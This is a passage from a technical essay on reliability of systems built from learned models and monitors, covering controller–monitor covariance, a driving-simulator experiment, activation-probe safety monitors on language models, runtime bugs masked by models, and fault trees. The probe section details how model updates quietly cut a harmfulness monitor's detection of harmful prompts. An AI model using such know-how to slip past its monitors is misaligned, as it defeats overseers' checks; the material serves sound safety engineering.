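Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, give a general model of such systems. On situation x, let p(x) be the probability that the controller fails and q(x) the probability that the monitor misses the failure. Averaged over all situations, in proportion to how often they occur, the probability of an accident is:

E[p × q] = E[p] × E[q] + Cov(p, q)

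E stands for the average. The covariance is positive if the controller tends to fail in situations where the monitor tends to miss failures, and negative if the controller tends to fail where the monitor works well.

In the example, E[q] is 0.18 both before and after retraining. The original controller has p = 0.01 everywhere, so the covariance is zero and the product E[p]E[q], 0.0018, correctly gives 18 accidents. After retraining, E[p] is 0.004 and the product is 0.00072, but the covariance adds 0.00143, which brings the total to 0.00215, or 21.5 accidents. A team could check the product against the original controller's accident record, find exact agreement, and then underestimate accidents by a factor of three after retraining by using the same method.

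The prediction can also be too high. If retraining had removed every hard hazard and left 40 easy ones, there would have been 2 accidents instead of the predicted 7.2. Popov and Strigini point out that nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, so the product isn't a safe upper limit.

They also warn about a common way of measuring coverage, in which testers divide the situations into classes, measure the monitor's coverage in each class, and weight the classes by how often they occur. This gives an average over situations, but the multiplication requires an average over hazards. To get that, testers would have to weight each class by how often the controller fails in it, and measure those weights again after every retraining. In the example, this would give the right answer, 10 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.70 = 21.5.

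Even this correction fails if the controller makes a different mistake in the same situation. Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that calculates sines and a checker that rejects any result above 1. The sine of 1 is about 0.84. If a faulty program returns 1.2 for this input, the checker always catches the error, but if another faulty program returns 0.5, the checker never does. The checker's coverage on this input is 100% for the first program and 0% for the second, so a coverage figure is meaningful only for a specified program.

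Old coverage figures remain valid if a change makes all hazards rarer or more common by the same factor. The researchers' example is hardware testing, in which engineers expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in use. This produces more faults of the same kinds, so the measured coverage should still apply, at least if the computer has time to recover between faults. There is no similar reason to expect retraining to keep the hazards in the same proportions.

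A change to the controller is guaranteed not to increase accidents only if it causes no failures in situations the controller used to handle correctly. A programmer can sometimes argue that a small code repair meets this condition, though even a repair can replace a bug the checker catches with one it misses. The argument is much harder to make for a neural network, because further training can change its output on any input.

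The model treats each output as either right or wrong. Guerin and colleagues object that this is too crude for learned perception, since a pedestrian detector may find three of four people, and the one it misses may be standing safely on the pavement. Terrosi and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment by counting a controller failure only when the car would crash.

### Five versions of a driving controller

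The experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controller was a single neural network trained by reinforcement learning to turn sensor data into driving actions. The researchers saved five versions of it during training. The monitor was ordinary code that used lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It tracked objects between successive scans, estimated their relative speed, and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to stop in time.

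There were 150 starting points in the simulated city, each with a route through 15 randomly chosen locations. The researchers combined each route with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios. They tested every version of the controller on all of them by a method of paired replay:

1. The controller drives without the monitor until it crashes or reaches its destination, while the simulator records the starting conditions and every action.
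2. The simulator repeats the same drive with the monitor switched on but unable to brake, and records its alerts.
3. Two seconds before the recorded crash, the monitor gains control of the brakes. If the car now avoids the collision, the crash counts as averted.

Rerunning each scenario with the monitor on would not have measured coverage, because a false alarm early in the drive could slow the car and keep it from meeting the same hazard.

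The table compares the second version of the controller with the fifth. These two had the fewest crashes without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Change with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
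| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

With twice as many vehicles, the later controller caused 26% fewer crashes by itself but 18% more with the monitor. The 4% increase in the lightest traffic could come from rounding in the published figures, but the increases at the other three traffic levels are too large for that. Averaged over all four levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. If the researchers had assumed that the monitor's coverage stayed the same, they would have calculated 0.107 for the later version, which is 39% too low.

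With the monitor, the fifth version crashed less often than the first at every traffic level, for instance 0.125 times per km instead of 0.228 in the lightest traffic. Replacing the first version with the fifth would therefore have made the car safer, but replacing the second with the fifth would have made it less safe. The third and fourth versions were worse than the second both with and without the monitor, so an ordinary test of the controller would have given a reason to reject them. The fifth passes that test, so the test would not have warned against replacing the second version with it.

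### How far the driving result goes

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. The simulated car was extremely immature. Even with the best controller, it crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor. A real car that is already fairly safe may improve differently. Five versions from a single course of training are also not enough to estimate how often coverage falls.

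In this experiment, the monitor's emergency braking was disabled until two seconds before a crash, so a false alarm could never cause an accident, such as a collision from behind. The researchers point out that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that would be safe on their own but make the monitor brake hard. Counting accidents caused by this braking could make an update look worse than it does in the table.

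The two-second limit may also explain part of the fall in coverage, if the later controllers drove faster. At the simulator's top speed of 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 1.7 seconds to stop, which leaves the monitor 0.3 seconds to react. Any earlier alert counted as a false alarm, even though a real car could have started braking then.

The researchers think the controller learned to avoid the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. This is plausible and fits the covariance model, but the published results do not break crashes down by type. The experiment also does not show whether coverage would fall further if the monitor were active during training. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* found that some agents trained this way came to depend on their safeguard.

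Nobody appears to have repeated the paired-replay experiment on a more mature driving system. Newer evidence comes from language models, although their monitors can lose coverage for a different reason.

### Monitors that read a model's internal values

Some language-model monitors, called activation probes, are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Engineers train a probe to give harmful prompts a high score, then choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Unlike the lidar monitor, which sensed the road independently, a probe gets its input from the model it monitors, so updating the model can change that input even if the prompts stay the same.

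Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open language models, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in about 1% to 3% of the tests after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. After fine-tuning, which is further training, it fell by at least that much in 43% to 54% of the tests.

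The tests were not independent, since many used the same updated model with a different probe or layer. But the gap between the two kinds of update was large and appeared in both models. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, which suggests the models still contained the relevant information in a changed form. Duan recommends retesting probes by default after any fine-tuning.

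However, AUC can miss an important change because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose a probe raises an alarm at 0.80 and an update lowers every score by 0.10. The prompts stay in the same order, so AUC is unchanged, but a harmful prompt that used to score 0.85 now scores 0.75 and no longer raises an alarm.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on 16 updates between publicly released models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it fixed afterward. In their 18 main comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

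An update doesn't always make a monitor miss more harmful prompts. Detection rose in all ten comparisons where false alarms doubled. But updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe detected from 73.8% to 36.5%, so the probe missed 2.4 times as many. AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, and none of Duan's AUC-based criteria would have classed the probe as out of date.

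Resetting the probe's threshold using stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to about 1% in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study. This requires no newly labelled data, but engineers still need labelled harmful prompts to measure how many of them the probe detects.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much larger failure, with a toxicity classifier's AUC falling from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. But they simulated updates by adding random noise to the model's internal values, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The noise may also have been larger than they say. They describe its effect as a turn of about 1 degree, but their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, which would turn a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. Shire and Kim's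 results are better evidence about real updates, and they show a shifted threshold far more often than a collapse.

### What joint testing can show

Testing the controller and monitor together avoids the covariance problem, because the test counts every accident regardless of how the two failures are related. The earlier night-driving calculation also works in reverse. If n independent trials all pass, the largest accident probability p that would still leave a 5% chance of this result is:

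(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of n drives has no accidents, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the probability of an accident is at most about 3/n per drive. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 3,000 drives without an accident, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. One accident in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, and two would raise it to about 6.3/n.

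To support a claim of at most one accident per 100,000 km, a car would have to drive about 300,000 km without one. If the controller creates a hazard every 1,000 km, that distance includes about 300 hazards. The multiplication argument is tempting because a team could stage 300 hazards in a simulator much faster than the controller would create them on the road. But the staged hazards might not match the controller's own mistakes.

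The limit also depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. A thousand drives along one dry road on the same afternoon are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand, because the conditions barely change between them.

An update weakens the evidence from earlier trials because they tested a different system. Suppose a car completes 3,000 drives without an accident, and engineers then retrain the estimator and run another 300, also without an accident. The new drives alone support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the probability of an accident per drive. Combining all 3,300 would lower the limit to 1 in 1,100, but only if the update left that probability unchanged, which is what the engineers need to find out. If a fleet completes 10,000 drives a week and receives a new model every week, accident-free driving can't support a limit below 3 in 10,000 for any single version,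 however many years the fleet operates.

Running the old and new systems on the same scenarios reveals more from a limited number of tests than running them on different ones. Suppose the old system has accidents in 18 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one in 15. If all 15 are among the original 18, the update has fixed three scenarios and broken none. If only 5 are, it has fixed 13 and broken 10. In the second case, the drop from 18 to 15 could easily be due to chance, and the 10 new accidents deserve investigation before anyone installs the update. Even if the update causes no new accidents in the 1,000 scenarios, it could still cause them in up to about 3 in 1,000 similar ones.

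Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together every time the learned part changes, and acknowledge that this is much more work than testing each separately. Some designs may not need this repeated joint assessment. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider systems in which one of two channels is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect. A perfect monitor would avert every hazard whatever mistakes the controller made, so retraining the controller could not reduce the monitor's coverage. That claim of perfection might be reasonable for a circuit that cuts the power above a fixed speed, but it would be very hard to defend for an emergency-braking monitor that first has to recognise a cyclist between two vans.

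## How a learned model conceals faults in the software that runs it

Conversely, a learned model can mask faults in its runtime, the conventional code that executes it. A language model's runtime includes the compiler that produces the machine instructions, the sampler that chooses each piece of text, the servers that handle requests, and the harness that runs an AI agent's tool calls. In the earlier notation, the faulty layer f′ is now part of the runtime, and the model is one of the later layers g.

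Suppose the runtime in the driving example swaps red and blue in every camera image. The estimator relies mainly on shape and size, so its average error grows only from 0.8 m to 1.1 m, and most of its estimates still pass a test with a 2 m tolerance. Ordinary code that looked for red brake lights would fail immediately.

A language model can also recover from errors during a task. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the runtime inserts a wrong digit into a calculation, the model may correct it two lines later. If a tool call fails, an agent can read the error message and try different arguments. If the model recovers, a test that scores only final answers records a success.

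Some models compensate for faults in the runtime better than others. An early version of *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for testing agents, had six harness bugs. The bugs in its tools mainly hurt GPT-5.4, which followed the documented parameter names literally, while Claude adapted to the error messages. The developers replaced the results from that version because the bugs were at least partly responsible for how the models ranked. If they had tested only Claude, they would have had less reason to suspect the tools.

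A strong model can also make a weak harness look adequate. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same generic harness for handling equipment budgets. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% and a much smaller Gemma model scored 75.0%, but the Gemma model reached 98.3% with a harness adapted to it. This is only indirect evidence, because the generic harness wasn't faulty, but it would have been almost impossible to tell from Gemini's score alone how much work that harness left to the model.

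### A workaround that hid a compiler bug

In August and September 2025, three runtime bugs worsened the answers some users got from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how a workaround for a different problem had hidden one of them.

The bug was in how the software selected tokens. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Claude's sampler uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose the text so far is "The sky is" and the most probable tokens are "blue" at 0.70, "clear" at 0.20 and "grey" at 0.09. With a threshold of 0.99, the sampler keeps these three and discards the rest.

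Finding the most probable tokens among many thousands takes time, especially when the calculation is spread over several chips. A top-k operation finds only the k most probable tokens, and an approximate version is faster because it allows mistakes among the least probable ones.

In December 2024, engineers found that the sampler on Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how randomly the sampler picks a token, and at zero the sampler should always pick the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround for this case.

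The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different steps could then get different results for which token had the highest probability. In a simplified example, bf16 can represent 0.6992 and 0.7031 but nothing in between. One step rounds the highest probability, 0.7025, up to 0.7031 and sets this as the maximum. The next step keeps only tokens whose probability reaches that maximum. If it uses the 32-bit value of 0.7025, it removes the most probable token.

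On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision problem. The engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

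The Boeing 777's software had a similar history. In both cases, engineers changed some code for a good reason without knowing that the code had also been suppressing another fault.

The sky example shows why the effect on users was so uneven. If the sampler drops "blue", it chooses "clear" about two-thirds of the time, which still makes an acceptable sentence. But if it drops a closing bracket that had a probability of 0.999, almost anything it chooses instead will break the program.

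The bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on the surrounding operations and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic, but they never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. They eventually switched to an exact top-k operation, which by then no longer had the speed penalty that had justified the approximation.

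### Why the evaluations missed the degradation

Two other bugs overlapped with this one. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how the servers shared work, that share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

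Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". It published no measurement of how often this happens, so we can't tell how much recovery contributed. The evaluations were also too noisy. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly and a fault affects 0.8% of requests, or about eight questions. Even if the model got all eight wrong, its score would fall by less than 1 percentage point, and recovery would make the drop smaller. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

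The company has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the misrouting, so some earlier tests probably never reached the faulty servers either. Users' complaints were a better signal but a confusing one, because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

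### Lost reasoning in a coding agent

A model can also work around missing information, at least for a while. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every request, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a bug that removed most of this reasoning.

On 26 March, the company released a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the model writes one block per turn, a healthy session would contain about ten blocks ten turns after resuming, while an affected session would contain one.

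The agent kept going, presumably because the conversation and the edited files were still available. Users noticed that it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use of the product.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One concerned message queues and ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

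Claude Code caches processed input to avoid processing it again, but the bug's repeated deletions made the cached copy useless, regardless of how good the model's answers were. Anthropic thinks this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out faster than expected. Counting cache misses, or reasoning blocks per request, might therefore have been a better way to detect the bug than any measure of answer quality.

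Several weeks of internal testing also showed no sign of harm from a deliberate change made that April, an instruction telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company withdrew the instruction.

Ordinary harness faults are common enough to make this a practical problem. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 3,864 reported bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, of which 67.0% affected what the tools did. The count excludes bugs that nobody noticed. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, which followed complaints about the Codex coding agent, describes a subtle bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce. The bug led to token sequences that were unusual for the model. The investigation also found that the model retried tasks with longer and longer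 timeouts, which could turn a failure into a delay.

### Wrong values that agents pass on

An agent can also hide a fault without recovering from it, by giving a confident answer based on a wrong value. This isn't strictly masking, because the wrong answer is a failure, but the user sees no more sign of the fault than if the agent had corrected it.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied this with faulty APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. They built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents how many records matched two or three conditions. Then they switched on faults inside the catalogue server. For example, the server might ignore the last condition, treat "and" as "or", or never report a total above 5. Every reply carried the standard success code, HTTP 200, and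 contained only a number. If an agent repeated a request, it got the same wrong number.

A harness can detect many of these faults with extra queries. Suppose 120 records are tumour samples, and 45 of those passed quality control. The server should then report 75 that did not pass, because the two groups must add up to 120. If it ignores the quality condition, it returns 120 for each group, and the counts add up to 240.

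The main experiment used 36 tasks, six kinds of fault and seven open-weight models. Without protection, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. The researchers then had another language model, with access to the extra queries, judge each result. The judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without. But the agents reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs, and 71.2% of all answers in runs with a fault were still wrong.

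The agents did respond to warnings in other ways. After a direct warning from an earlier version of the check, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Most of the agents seem to have given a number because the prompt had not said they could decline. When the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer, the rate of wrong answers after a warning from the full check fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, though it still ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

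Blocking the value worked much more reliably. The table shows the results when the harness withheld any count that failed the check and refused answers based on unchecked counts. The new faults are six kinds that the researchers wrote after they had finalized the method and tested on the harness without a model.

| Test | Wrong answers | Correct answers | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original faults, no protection | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
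| Original faults, enforcement | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |
| New faults, no protection | 61.1% | 38.9% | 0% |
| New faults, enforcement | 24.5% | 19.0% | 56.5% |

On the original faults, enforcement removed about five wrong answers for every correct one it lost, compared with fewer than two on the new faults. Much of the loss on the original faults probably came from a server that ignored the word "not". This corrupted the harness's own checking query but didn't affect the agent's question, so the harness withheld correct counts. When there was no fault, 84.9% of answers were correct both with and without enforcement.

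More capable models were not safer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.6% of the fault-free tasks correctly but gave wrong counts in 89.4% of the faulty runs, a higher rate than the open models' average. Enforcement reduced its rate of wrong counts to zero. Dip and colleagues can't release the logs of these runs because of company policy, so outsiders can't check them.

The faults are at least partly realistic, since 11 of 15 public research APIs silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request. When a filter name was slightly wrong, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. On nine of these services, agents with slightly wrong documentation gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs, and enforcement reduced this to 21.3%. In this test, enforcement also raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. The harness rejected the unknown filter name with an error, which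 gave the agent a chance to use the right one.

### How training adapts to a defect

Training can remove the last sign of a runtime fault. If engineers retrain the distance estimator on images in which red and blue are still swapped, its average error may fall back to 0.8 m, so the test results look normal. If somebody later repairs the runtime, the estimator gets worse, just as correcting one of two cancelling faults made the earlier two-line program fail.

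In reinforcement learning for language models, two programs usually run the same model. A fast sampler generates responses, and a trainer calculates how to change the weights. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because they use different numerical routines. The model then learns from responses that the trainer's version would have produced more or less often than the sampler did.

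Importance weights correct for this. Let q(v) be the probability that the sampler gives to token v, and p(v) the probability from the trainer. Multiplying the contribution of each sampled token by p(v)/q(v) restores the average that the trainer's own probabilities would have given:

Σ q(v) × [p(v)/q(v)] × f(v) = Σ p(v) × f(v),

where f(v) is whatever the trainer wants to average.

The same correction can hide a sampler bug. Suppose a bug makes the sampler produce a stray character with probability 0.05, while the trainer gives it 0.0001. The weight is 0.002, so the character itself has almost no influence on training. The learning curve looks healthy even though the sampler still produces the character one time in twenty.

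The correction doesn't fully account for the stray character's effect on the rest of each response. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a weight for a single token corrects for the choice of that token but not for how often the text before it occurs. The model may therefore practice continuing sensibly after stray characters, which would make the bug even harder to see in its answers.

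Weights can't correct every fault. If the sampler never produces a token to which the trainer assigns high probability, for example because it drops the top candidate, there are no samples of that token to weight. The sampler also has to report the probabilities it actually used. According to its documentation, version V1 of vLLM, a widely used open-source sampler, reports probabilities from before adjustments such as temperature.

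In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured how much a mismatch matters. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on an arithmetic game for 40 steps. One sampler stored its numbers in only 8 bits. Another kept the initial weights throughout, so it became increasingly out of date.

| Training method | Accuracy, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy, outdated sampler |
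|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with a matching sampler raised accuracy from the untrained model's 8.2% to 46.5%. With the 8-bit sampler, importance weights recovered most of the lost accuracy. The remaining 3.3-point gap could be chance, since the test had only 64 problems. A team that watched only accuracy would have had little reason to examine the sampler.

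The other correction, score centering, removes a part of the update that Li and colleagues call drift. Let s be the direction in which the weights must change to make a sampled token more likely, and a the token's advantage, meaning how much better than average the response is expected to turn out. The average update at a given point in the text is

E[a × s] = E[a] × E[s] + Cov(a, s),

averaged over the sampler's choices. If sampler and trainer match, E[s] is zero. If they don't, it points towards the sampler's probabilities. Wherever the response is going well, so that E[a] is positive, the first term therefore trains the model to imitate the sampler, defects included. Where the response is going badly, it pushes the model away. Score centering subtracts the average s to remove this term.

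This damage can take time to appear. After 20 steps with the 8-bit sampler and no correction, the model differed from a healthy one by only 1.6 times as much as two healthy runs usually differ from each other. After 40 steps, it differed by 12.7 times as much. The 8-bit sampler is a deliberate approximation rather than a bug, so these figures show how mismatches can behave but not how large the effect of a particular bug would be.

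Longer experiments have given conflicting results on how far importance weights can be trusted. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncating the weights at an upper limit stabilises training even with heavily compressed samplers. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), such corrections sometimes only delayed a collapse in training.

Engineers can at least record the correction weights, much as they would count a monitor's interventions. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), where ordinary numerical noise was the only source of mismatch, the weights stayed close to 1 and never reached their limits. If the weights moved away from 1 right after a software update, that would be a good reason to inspect the sampler. But the correction code can also contain mistakes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a bug in TRL, a popular training library, that in one setting replaced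 the separate ratio for each token with an average over the whole response. Training loss fell normally, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with another version.

### Comparing intermediate values with a reference

End-to-end scores are a poor test of a runtime because the model sits between the fault and the score. A better test compares intermediate values with those of a reference implementation, a slower or older version that engineers trust more. For a language model, it could work like this:

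1. Run the same model weights on the same prompts in both versions.
2. Record the tokens that reach the model, the probabilities it calculates, the shortlist of candidates and the chosen token.
3. At each position, give both versions the reference's text so far, so that one early difference doesn't change everything after it.
4. Find the earliest recorded value that differs by more than a set tolerance.

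The comparison can need far fewer prompts than benchmark runs. Suppose again that a fault affects 0.8% of requests and that the model recovers from half of these errors. A score of 80% would then fall by 0.32 percentage points. Two separate benchmark runs, one on each version, would need about 125,000 questions each for that drop to be twice its standard error. If the comparison detects every affected request, 373 prompts give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

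ServiceNow's AI researchers used this approach when they moved a training system to vLLM V1. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) reports that rewards and other training measures soon diverged from those of the old version. The team suspected the training objective needed a correction, but decided to repair the sampler first, because a correction could have compensated for a broken sampler and made the learning curve harder to interpret.

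V1 reported unadjusted probabilities, used different default settings for caching and scheduling, handled weight updates differently, and computed the final scores at lower precision than the trainer. Fixing the reported probabilities brought the average ratio between the two programs' probabilities back to almost exactly 1, but training still went wrong. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the probabilities have to be compared token by token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) does this by subtracting one log probability from the other for every token in a response.

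Choosing the tolerance is difficult because even versions without bugs differ slightly. If it is too small, rounding noise causes constant alarms, and if it is too large, real bugs go undetected. One solution is to remove the noise. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers checked every numerical routine in the model's calculation until the sampler and trainer agreed to the last bit. Exact agreement isn't possible for software that trades accuracy for speed. For that case, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends measuring how far the software's output probabilities have moved from those of an uncompressed version.

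The comparison also has to run under realistic conditions. Claude's top-k bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and could change when debugging tools were on, so recording the values might have hidden it. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so those results could serve as a reference, but testing there would not reveal the bug.

Agreement with a reference doesn't prove that either version is right. The ServiceNow team's test could show only that V1 now behaved like V0. V0 kept cached values after a weight update, although some of them came from the old weights, and the team deliberately copied this behavior in V1.

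Where no reference exists, engineers can check a property that any correct version must have, as in the count check for the catalogue server. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes another such check, used when a language model was converted to new software. Different prompts had to produce different internal values at the last position, but the converted model produced identical values because the software had left one of its weights unfilled. In the same project, a reconstruction error of 8.65 led the researchers to a separate bug, but after they fixed it the figure was still 8.58. The measure itself was faulty, so it could not have shown whether the repair had worked.

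## Tracing errors through the architecture before testing

Recording values between layers is most useful when engineers know which boundaries to record and which faults to look for together. They can work out much of this from the design, before running any tests, by describing how each layer can affect errors. A layer can create an error, pass one on unchanged, turn it into another type, or stop it.

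The Fault Propagation and Transformation Calculus (FPTC) is a notation for these descriptions. Each rule has the layer's input on the left of an arrow and its response on the right, with an asterisk for normal behaviour. Three rules for the driving system could read:

- estimator: * → late
- filter: late → wrong
- filter: missing → *

The estimator sometimes takes too long to process a normal image, so its distance arrives late. The filter treats every distance as current, which turns the timing error into an error in value. At 15 m/s, a distance to a stationary vehicle that arrives 0.2 seconds late is 3 m too large. If a distance is missing, the filter uses its own prediction, and the error does not spread past the filter.

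Paige, Rose and colleagues explain in *FPTC* how software can calculate the failure behaviour of a whole system from descriptions of its components' failure behaviour. Gallina, Dimov and Punnekkat describe the calculation in *Fuzzy-enabled Failure Behaviour Analysis for Dependability Assessment of Networked Systems* as passing errors around a network until nothing changes. The calculation finishes even if the architecture contains a loop, because the list of errors on each connection can only grow. With three error types and four connections, the lists can grow at most twelve times in total.

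The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a notation for the software and hardware of critical systems, has an error annex that does the same job. Engineers label a component as the source of an error, a path for it or a sink that stops it (Software Engineering Institute, 2016). They can also declare that a component never sends a certain type of error. The next component may rely on that declaration, but somebody has to verify it.

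The annex includes a library of error types. The single reading of 60 m differs from the previous value by more than a set limit, so the filter can recognise it. If the estimator doubles every distance from the first image on, each value looks plausible, so the error falls under the library's "undetectable value errors".

*Safety Annex for the Architecture Analysis and Design Language* describes a method that doesn't require engineers to write propagation rules. They add faults to a model of how the components behave, and a model checker, a program that explores the model's possible states, works out the effects. This avoids mistakes in handwritten rules, but it requires a model of each component's behaviour, which is hard to write for a learned estimator.

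### Three types of error in the driving system

Suppose the monitor has its own radar, and a "wrong" value means a distance that is too large or a braking request that is too weak. The planner treats a missing distance as an empty road and requests no braking.

| Layer | Missing input | Wrong input | Late input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Stops it | Passes it on | Makes it wrong |
| Planner | Makes it wrong | Passes it on | Passes it on |
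| Monitor, working | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Monitor, failed | Passes it on | Passes it on | Passes it on |

The estimator, filter and planner can each create all three types, which gives nine possible errors. None of them reaches the brakes while the monitor works. The next table shows what reaches the brakes when the monitor has failed.

| Layer that creates the error | Missing | Wrong | Late |
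|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | No error | Wrong | Wrong |
| Filter | Wrong | Wrong | Late |
| Planner | Missing | Wrong | Late |

Eight pairs of faults could therefore cause a collision. In each pair, the monitor fails and either the estimator gives a wrong or late distance, or either the filter or the planner produces any one of the three errors. A missing distance from the estimator is dangerous only if the monitor has also failed and the filter no longer fills gaps.

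These pairs are only candidates, because the rules ignore the size of an error. In the earlier braking example, doubled distances and a disconnected monitor led to a collision only when the planner also couldn't brake hard enough. An engineer who used only the table would expect a collision without that third fault.

### Minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a collision, and works backwards through "and" and "or" to the faults that could cause it. For the driving system, it has this form:

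collision = monitor failed AND (any of the eight errors OR (estimator's distance missing AND filter can't fill gaps))

A cut set is a set of faults that together cause the event. It is minimal if removing any one fault would prevent the event. This tree has nine minimal cut sets: the eight pairs and the set of three. A failed monitor, a wrong distance and a late planner also form a cut set, but it isn't minimal because the first two faults are enough to cause the event.

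Engineers often draw such trees by hand, and the Software Engineering Institute notes that because of the effort, many teams do safety analyses only once in a system's life. Manolios, who worked on a tool for avionics, says that a small change to the architecture can change the tree significantly. For instance, if a new filter no longer filled gaps, the set of three would become a ninth pair. Generating the tree from an annotated architecture keeps it up to date. The Software Engineering Institute (2014) demonstrated AADL-based safety analysis, including fault trees, on an aircraft's wheel brakes.

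### Trees for faults that cancel

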